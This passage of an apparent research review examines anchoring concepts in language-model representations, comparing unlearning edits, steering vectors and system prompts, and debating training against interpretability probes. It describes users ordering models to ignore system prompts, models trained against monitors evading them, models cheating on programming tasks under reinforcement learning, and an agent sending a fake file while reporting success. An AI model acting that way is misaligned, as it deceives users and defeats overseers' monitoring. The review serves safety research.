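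These runs don't prove that the number of layers caused the difference, because the edits also differed in strength and in which layers they changed. Still, none of the edits was both selective and durable. The failed broad edits may not have deleted the skill. Proud and Fram note that a model that no longer writes working programs, often because its answers break off early, could still represent much of its earlier knowledge of Perl.

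Small edits can also disappear when a developer saves the model. Training usually keeps weights at high precision, while released models use fewer digits. In the released format, for example, a weight near 0.0123 can only take values about 0.00006 apart, so rounding cancels any change smaller than half that. In early Perl experiments with two other methods, the saved models showed only between a seventh and a little under half of the effect measured during training. Developers need to test the exact version they plan to release.

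### Finding the location before deleting

The closest alternative to placement is to find where a trained model stores a concept and delete only that part of the model. Proud and Fram tried four such methods, and none clearly beat edits made without first locating the concept.

One method split some layers of Qwen3-1.7B into simpler components and deleted those associated with particular facts about films. This was more selective than deleting random components, but it began to damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts when accuracy on the target facts had fallen only from 90% to between 66% and 70%. A similar method, tested on a model with 67 million parameters, failed even on the facts used to develop the method. Weak edits left the facts in place, stronger ones damaged other knowledge, and the method sometimes selected the same component for different facts.

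Another method edited features linked to Harry Potter or Ireland in Gemma-2-2b, and the edited models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. But when Proud and Fram made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, several of the resulting models also resisted. The durability may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from choosing the right features.

The last method reset the embeddings of 140 tokens that named people, places and other entities, which cut recall of the related facts to 6%. Copying in embeddings from a similar model brought recall back to about 80%. But the copied embeddings contain knowledge of their own, since they raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model whose training data had excluded the entities. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the knowledge had remained in deeper layers.

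### What the failures mean for placement

Proud and Fram suggest that the search for locations failed partly because pretraining spreads related concepts across shared parameters. If they are right, developers need to keep a dangerous subject separate while the model learns it. Proud and Fram plan to test methods that direct what a model learns about a subject into removable parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that this kind of removal withstood retraining, although the test lasted only 75 steps.

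These results don't show that anchoring a direction would work better, because Proud and Fram did not test an anchored model. Such a model could fail in the same ways. As with the capitals, an anchored direction might affect whether the model states a fact but not whether it recognises it. If Perl and Bash rely on the same general programming ability, choosing a location for Perl in advance won't make them separate skills.

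The negative results are also limited, because Proud and Fram tested existing methods on small models and harmless topics. They think that stronger edits, followed by repairs to the damaged skills, might do better. The failures of these methods strengthen the case for trying placement, but they don't show that removal after training is impossible.

Placement also can't fully meet their first requirement, because a developer has to choose the target before training. If an evaluation later reveals an unanticipated dangerous capability, there will be no reserved direction or module to delete, and the developer will have to fall back on removal after training.

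## Editing representations compared with instructing by prompt

Fraser also hoped that anchoring would give developers more fundamental control than constraints in a prompt. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* doesn't define "fundamental". It could mean that a control acts on the network's computation instead of its input text, that it keeps working when a user's text contradicts it, or that it keeps working when someone else can change the weights. A control can have one of these properties without the others. The table compares three controls on these properties: the two interventions that Fraser and Wielopolski tested on colours, and a system prompt, which is a developer's written instructions at the start of a conversation.

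| Control | Acts on the computation? | Could withstand contradictory text? | Could withstand access to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Yes | Yes, if information can't bypass it | No, anyone can leave out the subtraction |
| Weight ablation | Yes | Yes, unless the text supplies what the model lost | Yes, if relearning costs enough |
| System prompt | Only through the text | Only if the model puts it above the user's text | No, anyone can delete it |

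The property that matters depends on who runs the model. Users of a hosted model can't reach its weights, so the developer needs a control that withstands their prompts. Once the weights are public, only ablation could work, and *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* proposes it for that case. But when Proud and Fram tried deletions on finished models, none were both selective and durable.

A prompt also works by changing a model's activations, so instructing by prompt and editing representations are less different than they seem. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this change by running the same answer through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. If a token's activation is (2, 1) without the instruction and (2.6, 1.8) with it, the instruction has moved it by (0.6, 0.8), just as adding that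 vector would. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompts that asked for sycophancy moved some tokens' activations a long way and barely affected others.

A prompt produces a different edit for each token, depending on the rest of the conversation, while suppression applies the same rule everywhere. An instruction can therefore adapt to its context, but the user's text is part of the same calculation and can change the result. A fixed edit can't adapt, but the user's text is less able to change its effect.

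### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and representation methods. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder entries, which tend to be about particular words more than abstract ideas. For each concept, the methods could learn from 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that didn't.

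The detection test used AUROC to measure how well each method picked out unseen passages that contained a concept. Some passages were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model had to answer everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. For prompting, another language model wrote a request to include the concept, which went in front of the instruction. The representation methods added a vector to the activations, at a strength chosen separately for each concept. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

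score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. An answer that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | What it changes | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, within a small learned subspace | – | 0.741 |
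| LoRA | Weights, through small added matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a dictionary entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, and its lead was much wider on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. On the 2B model, LoReFT did as well as prompting. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations. The benchmark therefore shows that adding a single vector was usually a weak way to steer, but not that all activation edits are weak.

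Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. A developer choosing a control can ignore this objection, because nearly every deployed chat model has had that training. But the objection does affect how to interpret the comparison, because instruction training built a strong connection between text and behaviour, while nobody had trained these models to respond to added vectors. Also, AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, whereas the main proposed use of anchoring is to remove one.

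### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was nearly the worst at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, and a concept raises both by 1. The first number hardly varies otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second varies for many other reasons, and later layers use it to choose words. A probe trained to tell whether the concept is present puts nearly all its weight on the first number, so it detects the concept almost perfectly, but adding its direction barely changes the output. The difference in means between activations with and without the concept is (1, 1), which is a noisier detector, but adding it changes the number that later layers use. This may partly explain why the difference in means steered more than twice as well as the probe.

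Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division among the entries of sparse autoencoders. One entry in an early layer of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary". Turning it up slightly did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over. The words that activated another entry, in a late layer, did not match its name, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. Few entries were good at both detecting a concept in the input and producing it in the output. When Arad and colleagues kept only the entries with a strong effect on the output, the steering score in one layer of the 9B model rose from 0.293 to 0.546, still about half the score for prompting.

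Adding a direction that detects a concept can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the difference-in-means direction for invented places made the model refuse less and invent more answers. For formatting, a single direction both distinguished plain JSON from JSON inside code fences and, when added, removed the fences from every answer.

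Galeone and colleagues built a second direction that detected invented places, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first. Many directions can detect the same thing, so one that works as a detector may or may not work as a control. They warn that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is, so a developer has to try the intervention to find out.

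Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain when a direction will work. For a small push along a direction, the change in the total probability p of the words that express a concept is approximately

change in p ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output scores overall. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the concept's words, so it can be negative. Responsiveness depends only on p, the probability the concept's words already have, and equals √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1%, so the same push has about a fifth of the effect at 1%.

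Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced a direction's effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the direction could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. All three quantities depend on the context. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for a concept separately in different contexts, the cosine similarity between those directions was usually below 0.2, and a direction used in a different context kept at most 40% of its alignment.

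This is a problem for any fixed direction, including an anchored one. Anchoring pulls a concept toward v wherever the concept is labeled as present, but it doesn't make later layers respond to v in the same way everywhere. However, Shafran and Geva improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, by restricting probes to the directions that later layers responded to most. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A developer who can choose a direction might therefore be able to choose one that works for both detection and control, at least in ordinary models.

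The choice of labelled examples matters too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the most effective vectors came from states in which a model was about to produce a behaviour, and that it was not enough for the behaviour to appear in the text. The "California" experiment by Cloud and colleagues used states in which the model was about to produce the behaviour. Fraser's labels cover whole passages and don't single out those states, so the labels may work well for monitoring but poorly for control.

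### When the user's text works against the instruction

AxBench did not cover concept removal or hostile users. Wu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AxBench, covered both in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (May 2025). They trained vectors so that adding one made an answer with the concept more likely than an answer without it, and removing the vector's component did the reverse. The removal step in training was one-sided, like the suppression in Fraser's colour experiments. In the tests, however, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the vector whether or not the concept was present.

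These vectors were compared with system prompts that told the model to avoid a concept. In one test, the user's request was worded to draw out the concept. In another, the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine whether the concept is absent, how fluent the response is, and how well it follows the request.

| Model and layer | Request for the concept: prompt | Request for the concept: vector | Order to disregard: prompt | Order to disregard: vector |
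|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt still worked when a user only asked for the forbidden concept, and it beat the vector in every comparison. It usually failed when the user told the model to ignore the prompt, especially in larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better also follow the instruction to ignore earlier ones. Vectors resisted this instruction much better than the prompt did, except at layer 31 of the 9B model, so choosing a poor layer can cancel their advantage.

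This is the best evidence that control through representations is more robust than a prompt, but it has two weaknesses. First, an order to disregard the system prompt is an attack specifically on system prompts. Someone who knew that the developer was subtracting a vector would try something else, such as rewording the request until the concept no longer lay along the vector's direction. Second, such orders were tested on only 20 rules about the form of an answer, while the other test used AxBench's concepts, so the two halves of the table can't be compared.

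The position of the instruction also matters. In another test on the 12B model, the user's message contained many examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector was much better at keeping the model to the rule than a system prompt placed before this message, but only about as good as one placed after it. Developers can therefore get some of the same protection by placing the system prompt after the user's message, although the model was then more likely to reveal its instructions.

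### Comparisons from 2026

In later work, the gap is narrower on some tasks and unchanged on others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". The table shows the paper's scores for Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over language, personality and sentiment. The trained vectors use the method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*.

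| Goal | Prompt | Difference in means | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Narrower | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Vectors worked as well as the prompt on broad goals but much worse on exact ones. A vector might therefore work well for making a model generally less hostile. A developer would probably need finer control to stop the model from explaining how to exploit a security flaw while still letting it explain how to patch one, though Xu and colleagues did not test any safety-critical subjects.

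Better steering vectors can outperform prompts, at least at adding concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte trained an edit to reproduce the changes that successful prompts make inside a model. The edit uses one direction per layer but calculates a separate strength for each token from that token's activation. On AxBench's concepts for layer 20, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Earlier vectors may therefore have performed worse largely because they added the same amount to every token. The improvement on the 2B model came with less relevant answers.

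On formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B succeeded 85.7% of the time with the prompt alone, 71.9% with the best edit alone, and 93.1% with a prompt and an edit at one layer. Combining them also raised success in the other three models, though it sometimes made the output less coherent. The edit may be most useful as an addition to a prompt.

Sparse autoencoders have improved less. Jørgensen and Hansen matched dictionary entries to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. This made steering nearly as effective as LoRA, but prompting still worked better.

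### What placement could change

None of these studies used concepts that developers had placed in advance, so they can't settle whether anchored directions would do better. They might, because if a network trains with harmfulness anchored at v, its later layers can learn to use v throughout training, whereas they may not use a direction found afterwards. The decoder in the colour autoencoder had no other input, but a transformer's later layers have other information available, and no term in the anchoring loss rewards them for using the anchor.

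In the closest test so far, Guide Labs could look up the direction of every labelled concept in Steerling-8B, yet about a third of the concepts it tested never responded to steering. The company also compared its result on harmful prompts with a fine-tuned model, not a prompted one. Editing activations instead of text doesn't in itself make control stronger or more reliable, because the effect depends on what the rest of the network does with the edited activation.

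An anchor that later layers ignore could also give a developer false confidence that suppression has removed the concept. Full suppression always sets the reading along v to zero at the anchor's layer, so the monitor would read zero even if the model's answers did not change.

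## Whether training on internal representations makes them less trustworthy

Rewarding a network's activations for looking a certain way can make them easier for a developer to read, but the reading may stop reflecting what the network computes. Optimising against a monitor can produce a model that evades it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

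In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving. Steven Byrnes agrees with this warning for straightforward training of language models, but thinks some other designs could avoid the problem (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). Much of the recent argument has been about Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools and wants to use them during training.

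### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, sets out a programme for controlling what a model learns from each training example. In its example, a model trains on simple arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the voice. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the learning signal into labelled parts, and wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and discard the voice.

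Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate part of the signal fails because fitting the data still requires it, so the model learns it another way. The company therefore tries to make the behaviour it wants easier to learn than any way around the intervention, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

The first published experiment is simpler than this programme, because it doesn't select among parts of the learning signal. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model, to make fewer false claims. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's long factual answers by searching the web, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate those judgements. The probes were used as follows:

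1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. Two further probes score the passage, one for retractions and one for corrections. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring passages more likely.

The reward also depends on whether the passage is legible and on topic. Computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

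To keep training from distorting the probe scores, the two scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the passage the trained model wrote. Changes in the trained model's activations can therefore affect the reward only by changing its text.

### How far the reading survived

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model on its own made 10% fewer false claims, so most of the reduction didn't come from a lasting change in the model. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from fixing individual claims. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims without this training.

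The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Its scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, although its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The most relevant test for anchoring is whether the scoring probes still worked after training had optimised against them. Prasad and colleagues applied the probes to either the frozen copy or the trained model to pick the best of 32 passages. Gemini judged the chosen passages successful about equally often in both cases. This is good evidence that the probes still worked on the trained model, though the comparison used a single training run. The probe that detects false claims also kept working, but that is weaker evidence because training never rewarded the model for changing that probe's output.

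In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that heavier training made the model incoherent before it undermined the probe. McGrath would not yet use the approach to train a frontier model, and chief technology officer Dan Balsam would not use it to make a model less deceptive. They could check the hallucination probes against web searches, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model meant to deceive someone.

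### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Critics want developers to keep interpretability as a test and not use it in training. If training removes bad behaviour from a model's answers, a developer can still look inside the model for signs of it. If training also used the internal readings, a clean reading could mean the behaviour has gone or that the reading no longer detects it. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already proved that it damages monitoring, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

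The post replies that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that some goals may be easier to specify through a model's internals. For example, a developer may care whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

Defenders also argue that using a probe is riskiest when its reading goes directly into the loss, because the backward pass then adjusts the model's weights specifically to change that reading. When the reading only determines a reward, this direct pressure disappears. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, reports a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues, but warns that indirect pressure remains, since training still favours text that the probe scores well.

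*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this indirect pressure mostly helps if the probe starts out accurate. Suppose a model writes 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the probe flags 95 of the bad ones and none of the good. Of the 105 unflagged answers, 100 are good, so training mainly reinforces good behaviour.

The same numbers also support the critics. If training eliminates every kind of answer that the probe flags and leaves the others in the same proportions, bad answers fall from 50% to about 5%, but the probe detects none of the remaining bad answers.

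An accurate probe can also make a poor reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. Goodfire's task may have been unusually favourable, as the July review suggests, because a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit when it doesn't know.

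Readings can fail even when nobody trains against them. In another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues that the review describes, models learned to cheat on programming tasks through ordinary reinforcement learning. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe trained on the same kind of task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a penalty based on a probe did not increase this drift. The models had also become more likely to call the cheating acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deceptive. An anchor for deception could fail in the same way if developers stopped applying it before reinforcement learning began.

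Both sides accept that developers need some independent check. Goodfire proposes training with tools that need few resources and testing with different, more resource-intensive ones, but acknowledges that tools that rest on the same assumptions may fail together. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* recommends against repeatedly refitting a probe during training, because this pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. If the probe stays fixed, a researcher can probably fit a new one after training.

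### Placing, penalising and rewarding

Goodfire's main defence doesn't apply to anchoring, because anchoring's terms are part of the loss and the backward pass adjusts weights specifically to change the reading along the anchor. If anchoring is safer than training against a probe, the reason must be how it constrains the representation.

| Use of a representation | What training favours | How the reading could mislead |
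|---|---|---|
| Placing it | A high reading on labelled examples | The reading is high, but the rest of the network ignores it |
| Penalising it | A low reading | The reading is low, but the behaviour continues |
| Rewarding text through it | Text that gets a good reading | The text scores well without having the quality that the developer wanted |

In reply to the objection that training on internal representations makes them less trustworthy, Fraser argues that anchoring adds no gradient signal against representing any concept, so it does not push a model to hide one. Fraser expects anchoring to help the network learn the concept during training, and developers remove it only afterward.

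This reply fits the attractive term, which affects where a network represents deception but doesn't penalize representing it. Hiding the concept wouldn't improve the network's score on this term, but neither would deleting a second copy.

### Pressure from the repulsive terms

Fraser's reply is less convincing for the repulsive terms. In the colour autoencoder with an axis reserved for red, these terms act on red as well. Pure red is labelled only 8% of the time it appears, and the other 92% of the time, training pushes it off its own axis.

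This pressure is strongest early in training, because the schedule makes the anchor dominant only from about step 200. With about 64 colours in each batch, pure red appears about 25 times before then, and only about two of those samples have a label. Meanwhile, the reconstruction error trains the network to distinguish red from other colours, so it has to start representing red somewhere other than the reserved axis.

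During this phase, training lowers the reading for red while still rewarding the network for representing red. Critics of training against monitors worry about this combination. A penalty that applies only at the monitored location favours representing red elsewhere, even though Fraser is right that no term penalises red wherever it appears. A low reading early in training would therefore be poor evidence that the network hadn't learned the concept.

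The anchor later pulls red back toward its axis, which leaves the autoencoder little capacity to store a second copy of red elsewhere. Activations have length 1, so if red points exactly along its axis, its values on all the other axes must be zero. In practice, small values remain on those axes after ablation. The original decoder couldn't reconstruct red from them, but it had never been trained to. Training a new decoder on the ablated activations would show whether red can still be identified from them.

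A transformer has many layers and token states, so there are more places where a copy of the concept could remain. Later layers may have started to use the early representation, and the anchoring loss does not require them to stop. Fraser's argument for anchoring early makes this more worrying, because if early training sets structure that is hard to change, clearing the axis first could fix the concept in the wrong place.

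Labels for real text add another risk, because an annotator looking for deception would probably miss the same subtle kinds every time. In the colour experiments, every shade of red that mattered had some chance of getting a label, so the anchor eventually acted on all of them. With deception, the anchor would never act on the missed examples, but repulsion would act on all of them. The model could end up with obvious lies on the reserved axis and subtle ones elsewhere, so the reading would be lowest for the lies that developers most need help finding.

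Researchers could look for these copies by training matched networks with and without repulsion. After removing the anchored component from every state, they could fit new probes and check whether the networks trained with repulsion retain more information about red. They could also record the direction that best identifies red at the end of the clearing phase, then test whether that direction still best identifies red once red is anchored. To imitate an annotator's blind spot, they could label red when it appears as a word but never when it appears as a hex code.

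A fresh probe might find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers would also need to suppress the anchored direction and test whether the model can still mix red correctly. If it can, they could suppress the early direction as well to find out whether the model relies on that copy. A developer might avoid some of the problem by applying repulsion only to examples known not to contain the concept, although the repulsive terms would then need labels.

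### Whether Steerling-8B's concepts drive its answers

The LessWrong post that doubted whether Steerling-8B's labelled concepts have any causal effect on its answers also calls Guide Labs' concept loss an obvious example of "the most forbidden technique".

That comparison is only partly fair. The concept loss mostly places concepts, but it also penalises a concept's activation wherever the annotator missed the subject, which creates the same risk as repulsion.

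The linear output path partly resolves the doubt about causal effect. In the earlier example, switching off "explosives" halved the score for "fuse", so the concept did affect that score. But a concept's effect on the model's choice of word also depends on how much it adds to the other words' scores, because adding 2 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The concept module also comes after the transformer's last layer, when most of the computation is finished. The model might favour "fuse" because it is copying an earlier phrase, while "explosives" is active only because the passage is about explosives. The score would divide into the same parts whether or not the concept had influenced the earlier computation. To find out whether it had, a researcher would have to change the earlier activations that represent the concept and see whether the model still favours "fuse".

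## Experiments needed for harmfulness, deception and security knowledge

On the research fundraising site Manifund, Fraser describes four milestones for moving from colours to concepts that matter for safety. The first was the colour autoencoder, and the second is the small transformer that mixes colours. The third is a small language model that Fraser would train from scratch, and the fourth would add anchors to an existing model with public weights. Sycophancy is the leading safety target for the language models. The plan does not include experiments on deception or security knowledge, so tests of those have to draw on what went wrong in related research.

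### From red to an abstract operation

So far, Fraser has placed red on an axis of the transformer but hasn't tried to remove it. The next stage adds a removal test and anchors an operation, such as addition, instead of a colour. An operation is a better stand-in for a dangerous capability because it is more like a skill. But if every operation has its own symbol, the anchor could attach to the symbol, just as it attached to the token "red". A stricter version, which isn't in Fraser's plan, would give one operation several symbols and label only equations that use some of them. If suppression then stopped the model from performing the operation only when it was written with the labelled symbols, the anchor would have captured only part of the skill.

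The next experiment is Fraser's test of whether a model can lose the ability to complete equations but still judge finished ones. In a real model, the equivalent would be losing the ability to write an exploit but still recognising one.

Success would create a risk, because people can also use a model that checks answers to find them. With 216 colours, someone could try every possible answer to "red + blue =" and keep the one that the model classifies as true. Proud and Fram recovered the names of capital cities in much the same way. A long program has far too many possible versions to try one by one, but another model could propose plausible candidates. The colour experiment should therefore also measure how many guesses an attacker needs.

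There is some evidence that the ability to produce harmful answers is separate from the ability to recognise harmful requests in real models. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched models of 8 to 32 billion parameters for weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, and the same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities.

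Anchoring would have to do better than this, since Orgad and colleagues got their results without changing pretraining. Their results also suggest that success with harmfulness might not carry over to security knowledge. The separation appeared mainly in models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, so a small language model would need similar training to make the comparison fair.

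### Simpler concepts before deception

Fraser, writing as z0u, gives a good reason for starting with colours. If an anchor failed in a language model, the cause could be the method or any of the many other things that can go wrong in training.

Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, used to employ Fraser and recommended the project to a funder. In comments on the proposal, Hoogland worried that Fraser would move to small language models too late and then to large ones too early. Hoogland was also wary of jumping straight to a concept as abstract as deception and asked which simpler interventions Fraser could demonstrate in small language models. Fraser replied that the third milestone would begin with sentiment, formality and refusal.

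This order makes failures easier to interpret. People can usually judge the sentiment or formality of a passage by reading it, so if an anchor for either one fails, bad labels are unlikely to be the cause. Refusal is closer to a safety target because it concerns the model's behaviour. But labelling these three concepts doesn't require knowing what the model believes, so success with them would be only weak evidence that anchoring works for deception.

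Sycophancy is a reasonable next target for anchoring because researchers can detect it by comparing a model's answers to different users, though this also makes anchoring less necessary. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that developers can probably reduce sycophancy by measuring it and adjusting ordinary training. A model that strategically deceives its developers, however, might behave well whenever they test it.

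### What labels each concept needs

An anchor can only be as specific as its labels. For each concept, the table gives the minimum that a label should establish and examples that should not get the label. The entries for harmfulness and security knowledge are inferred from the failures of probes and removal methods, while those for sycophancy and deception follow published labelling schemes more closely.

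| Concept | What the label should establish | Examples to leave out | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | The answer would help someone do harm | Harmless requests with alarming words | Alarming vocabulary |
| Sycophancy | The model changed its answer to suit the user | Agreement with a true statement | Agreement or warmth |
| Deception | The model tried to create a belief that it had reason to think false | Honest mistakes, fiction, admitted failures | False text |
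| Security knowledge | The text teaches an offensive skill | Instructions for patching the same flaw | Any text about security |

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates three behaviours. If a user says an answer is 5 and the model would otherwise say 6, repeating 5 is sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who is right is genuine agreement, and telling the user "You are fantastic" is praise, whatever the answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found separate factors for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement in people's ratings of chatbots. People associated excitement with positive qualities, so an anchor trained on overall sycophancy ratings might lead a developer to suppress friendliness that users like.

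*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for sycophantic agreement by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it agrees with opposite statements, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with both. Steering against agreement cut agreement on those topics by 89%, but also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with facts.

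False text is a poor substitute for deception because it includes fiction and honest mistakes but excludes reports that mislead by omission. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence. In one of its tasks, models had to forward an email with a cabinet's return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the same name, sent it instead, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second model received the higher score for task completion.

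Zhang and colleagues compare each report with what the model had observed and done by then. They label false claims, omissions and evasive wording separately, and don't count honestly reported failures. The comparison establishes what information the model had, but they state that their labels concern its reporting and not its intent.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests investigating intent by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. A researcher could similarly change what a model knows about its listener and see whether its statement changes.

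A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. When the same researchers told Google's Gemini that it was another company's model, Qwen, it kept to that identity under most questioning. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case labelling its answers as lies would be wrong. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by basing labels on a model's written reasoning, but they would then label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it.

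These requirements conflict with Fraser's wish to anchor concepts early. Nobody can label a model's own lies or flattery until it can hold a conversation, and by then most of its training is over. A labeller could mark lies told by people in the pretraining text, but the anchor might then represent lying only as a topic. An experiment could use those lies to anchor deception early, then check whether the model's own lies, labelled later, align with the same direction. If they don't, early anchoring won't work for deception with the labels available at that stage.

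For security knowledge, researchers could start with a harmless stand-in such as Perl, the programming language that Proud and Fram tried to remove. They could control when the model first sees Perl and which programs have labels, then grade the model's programs by running them. They would need pairs of real texts, one exploiting a flaw and the other patching it, only after those experiments.

### Tests that could count against each use

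Each proposed use needs a comparison that anchoring could lose. The table sets out one for each.

| Use | Compare with | Measure | Result that would count against anchoring | Source of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Probes refitted with the same labels | Cases detected at a fixed false-alarm rate | The probes do as well, or a capability grows while the reading stays flat | Inferred from studies of probes |
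| Intervention | Unanchored models, random axes and filtered training data | Loss of the target, damage to nearby skills, relearning cost | Removal is no more selective or durable | Fraser's plan, extended with tests from Proud and Fram |
| Control | A system prompt and ordinary fine-tuning | Target behaviour under attack, quality on harmless requests | Either alternative works as well | Inferred, with a precedent in Wu and colleagues |

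### Comparing a fixed reading with a probe

A developer who anchors a concept already has labelled examples and could use them to fit a probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) concludes that retraining a probe on a new model takes little compute and is usually preferable to transferring an old one, if the labelled texts are still available. Anchoring therefore has to beat a probe refit at every checkpoint, not just an old one.

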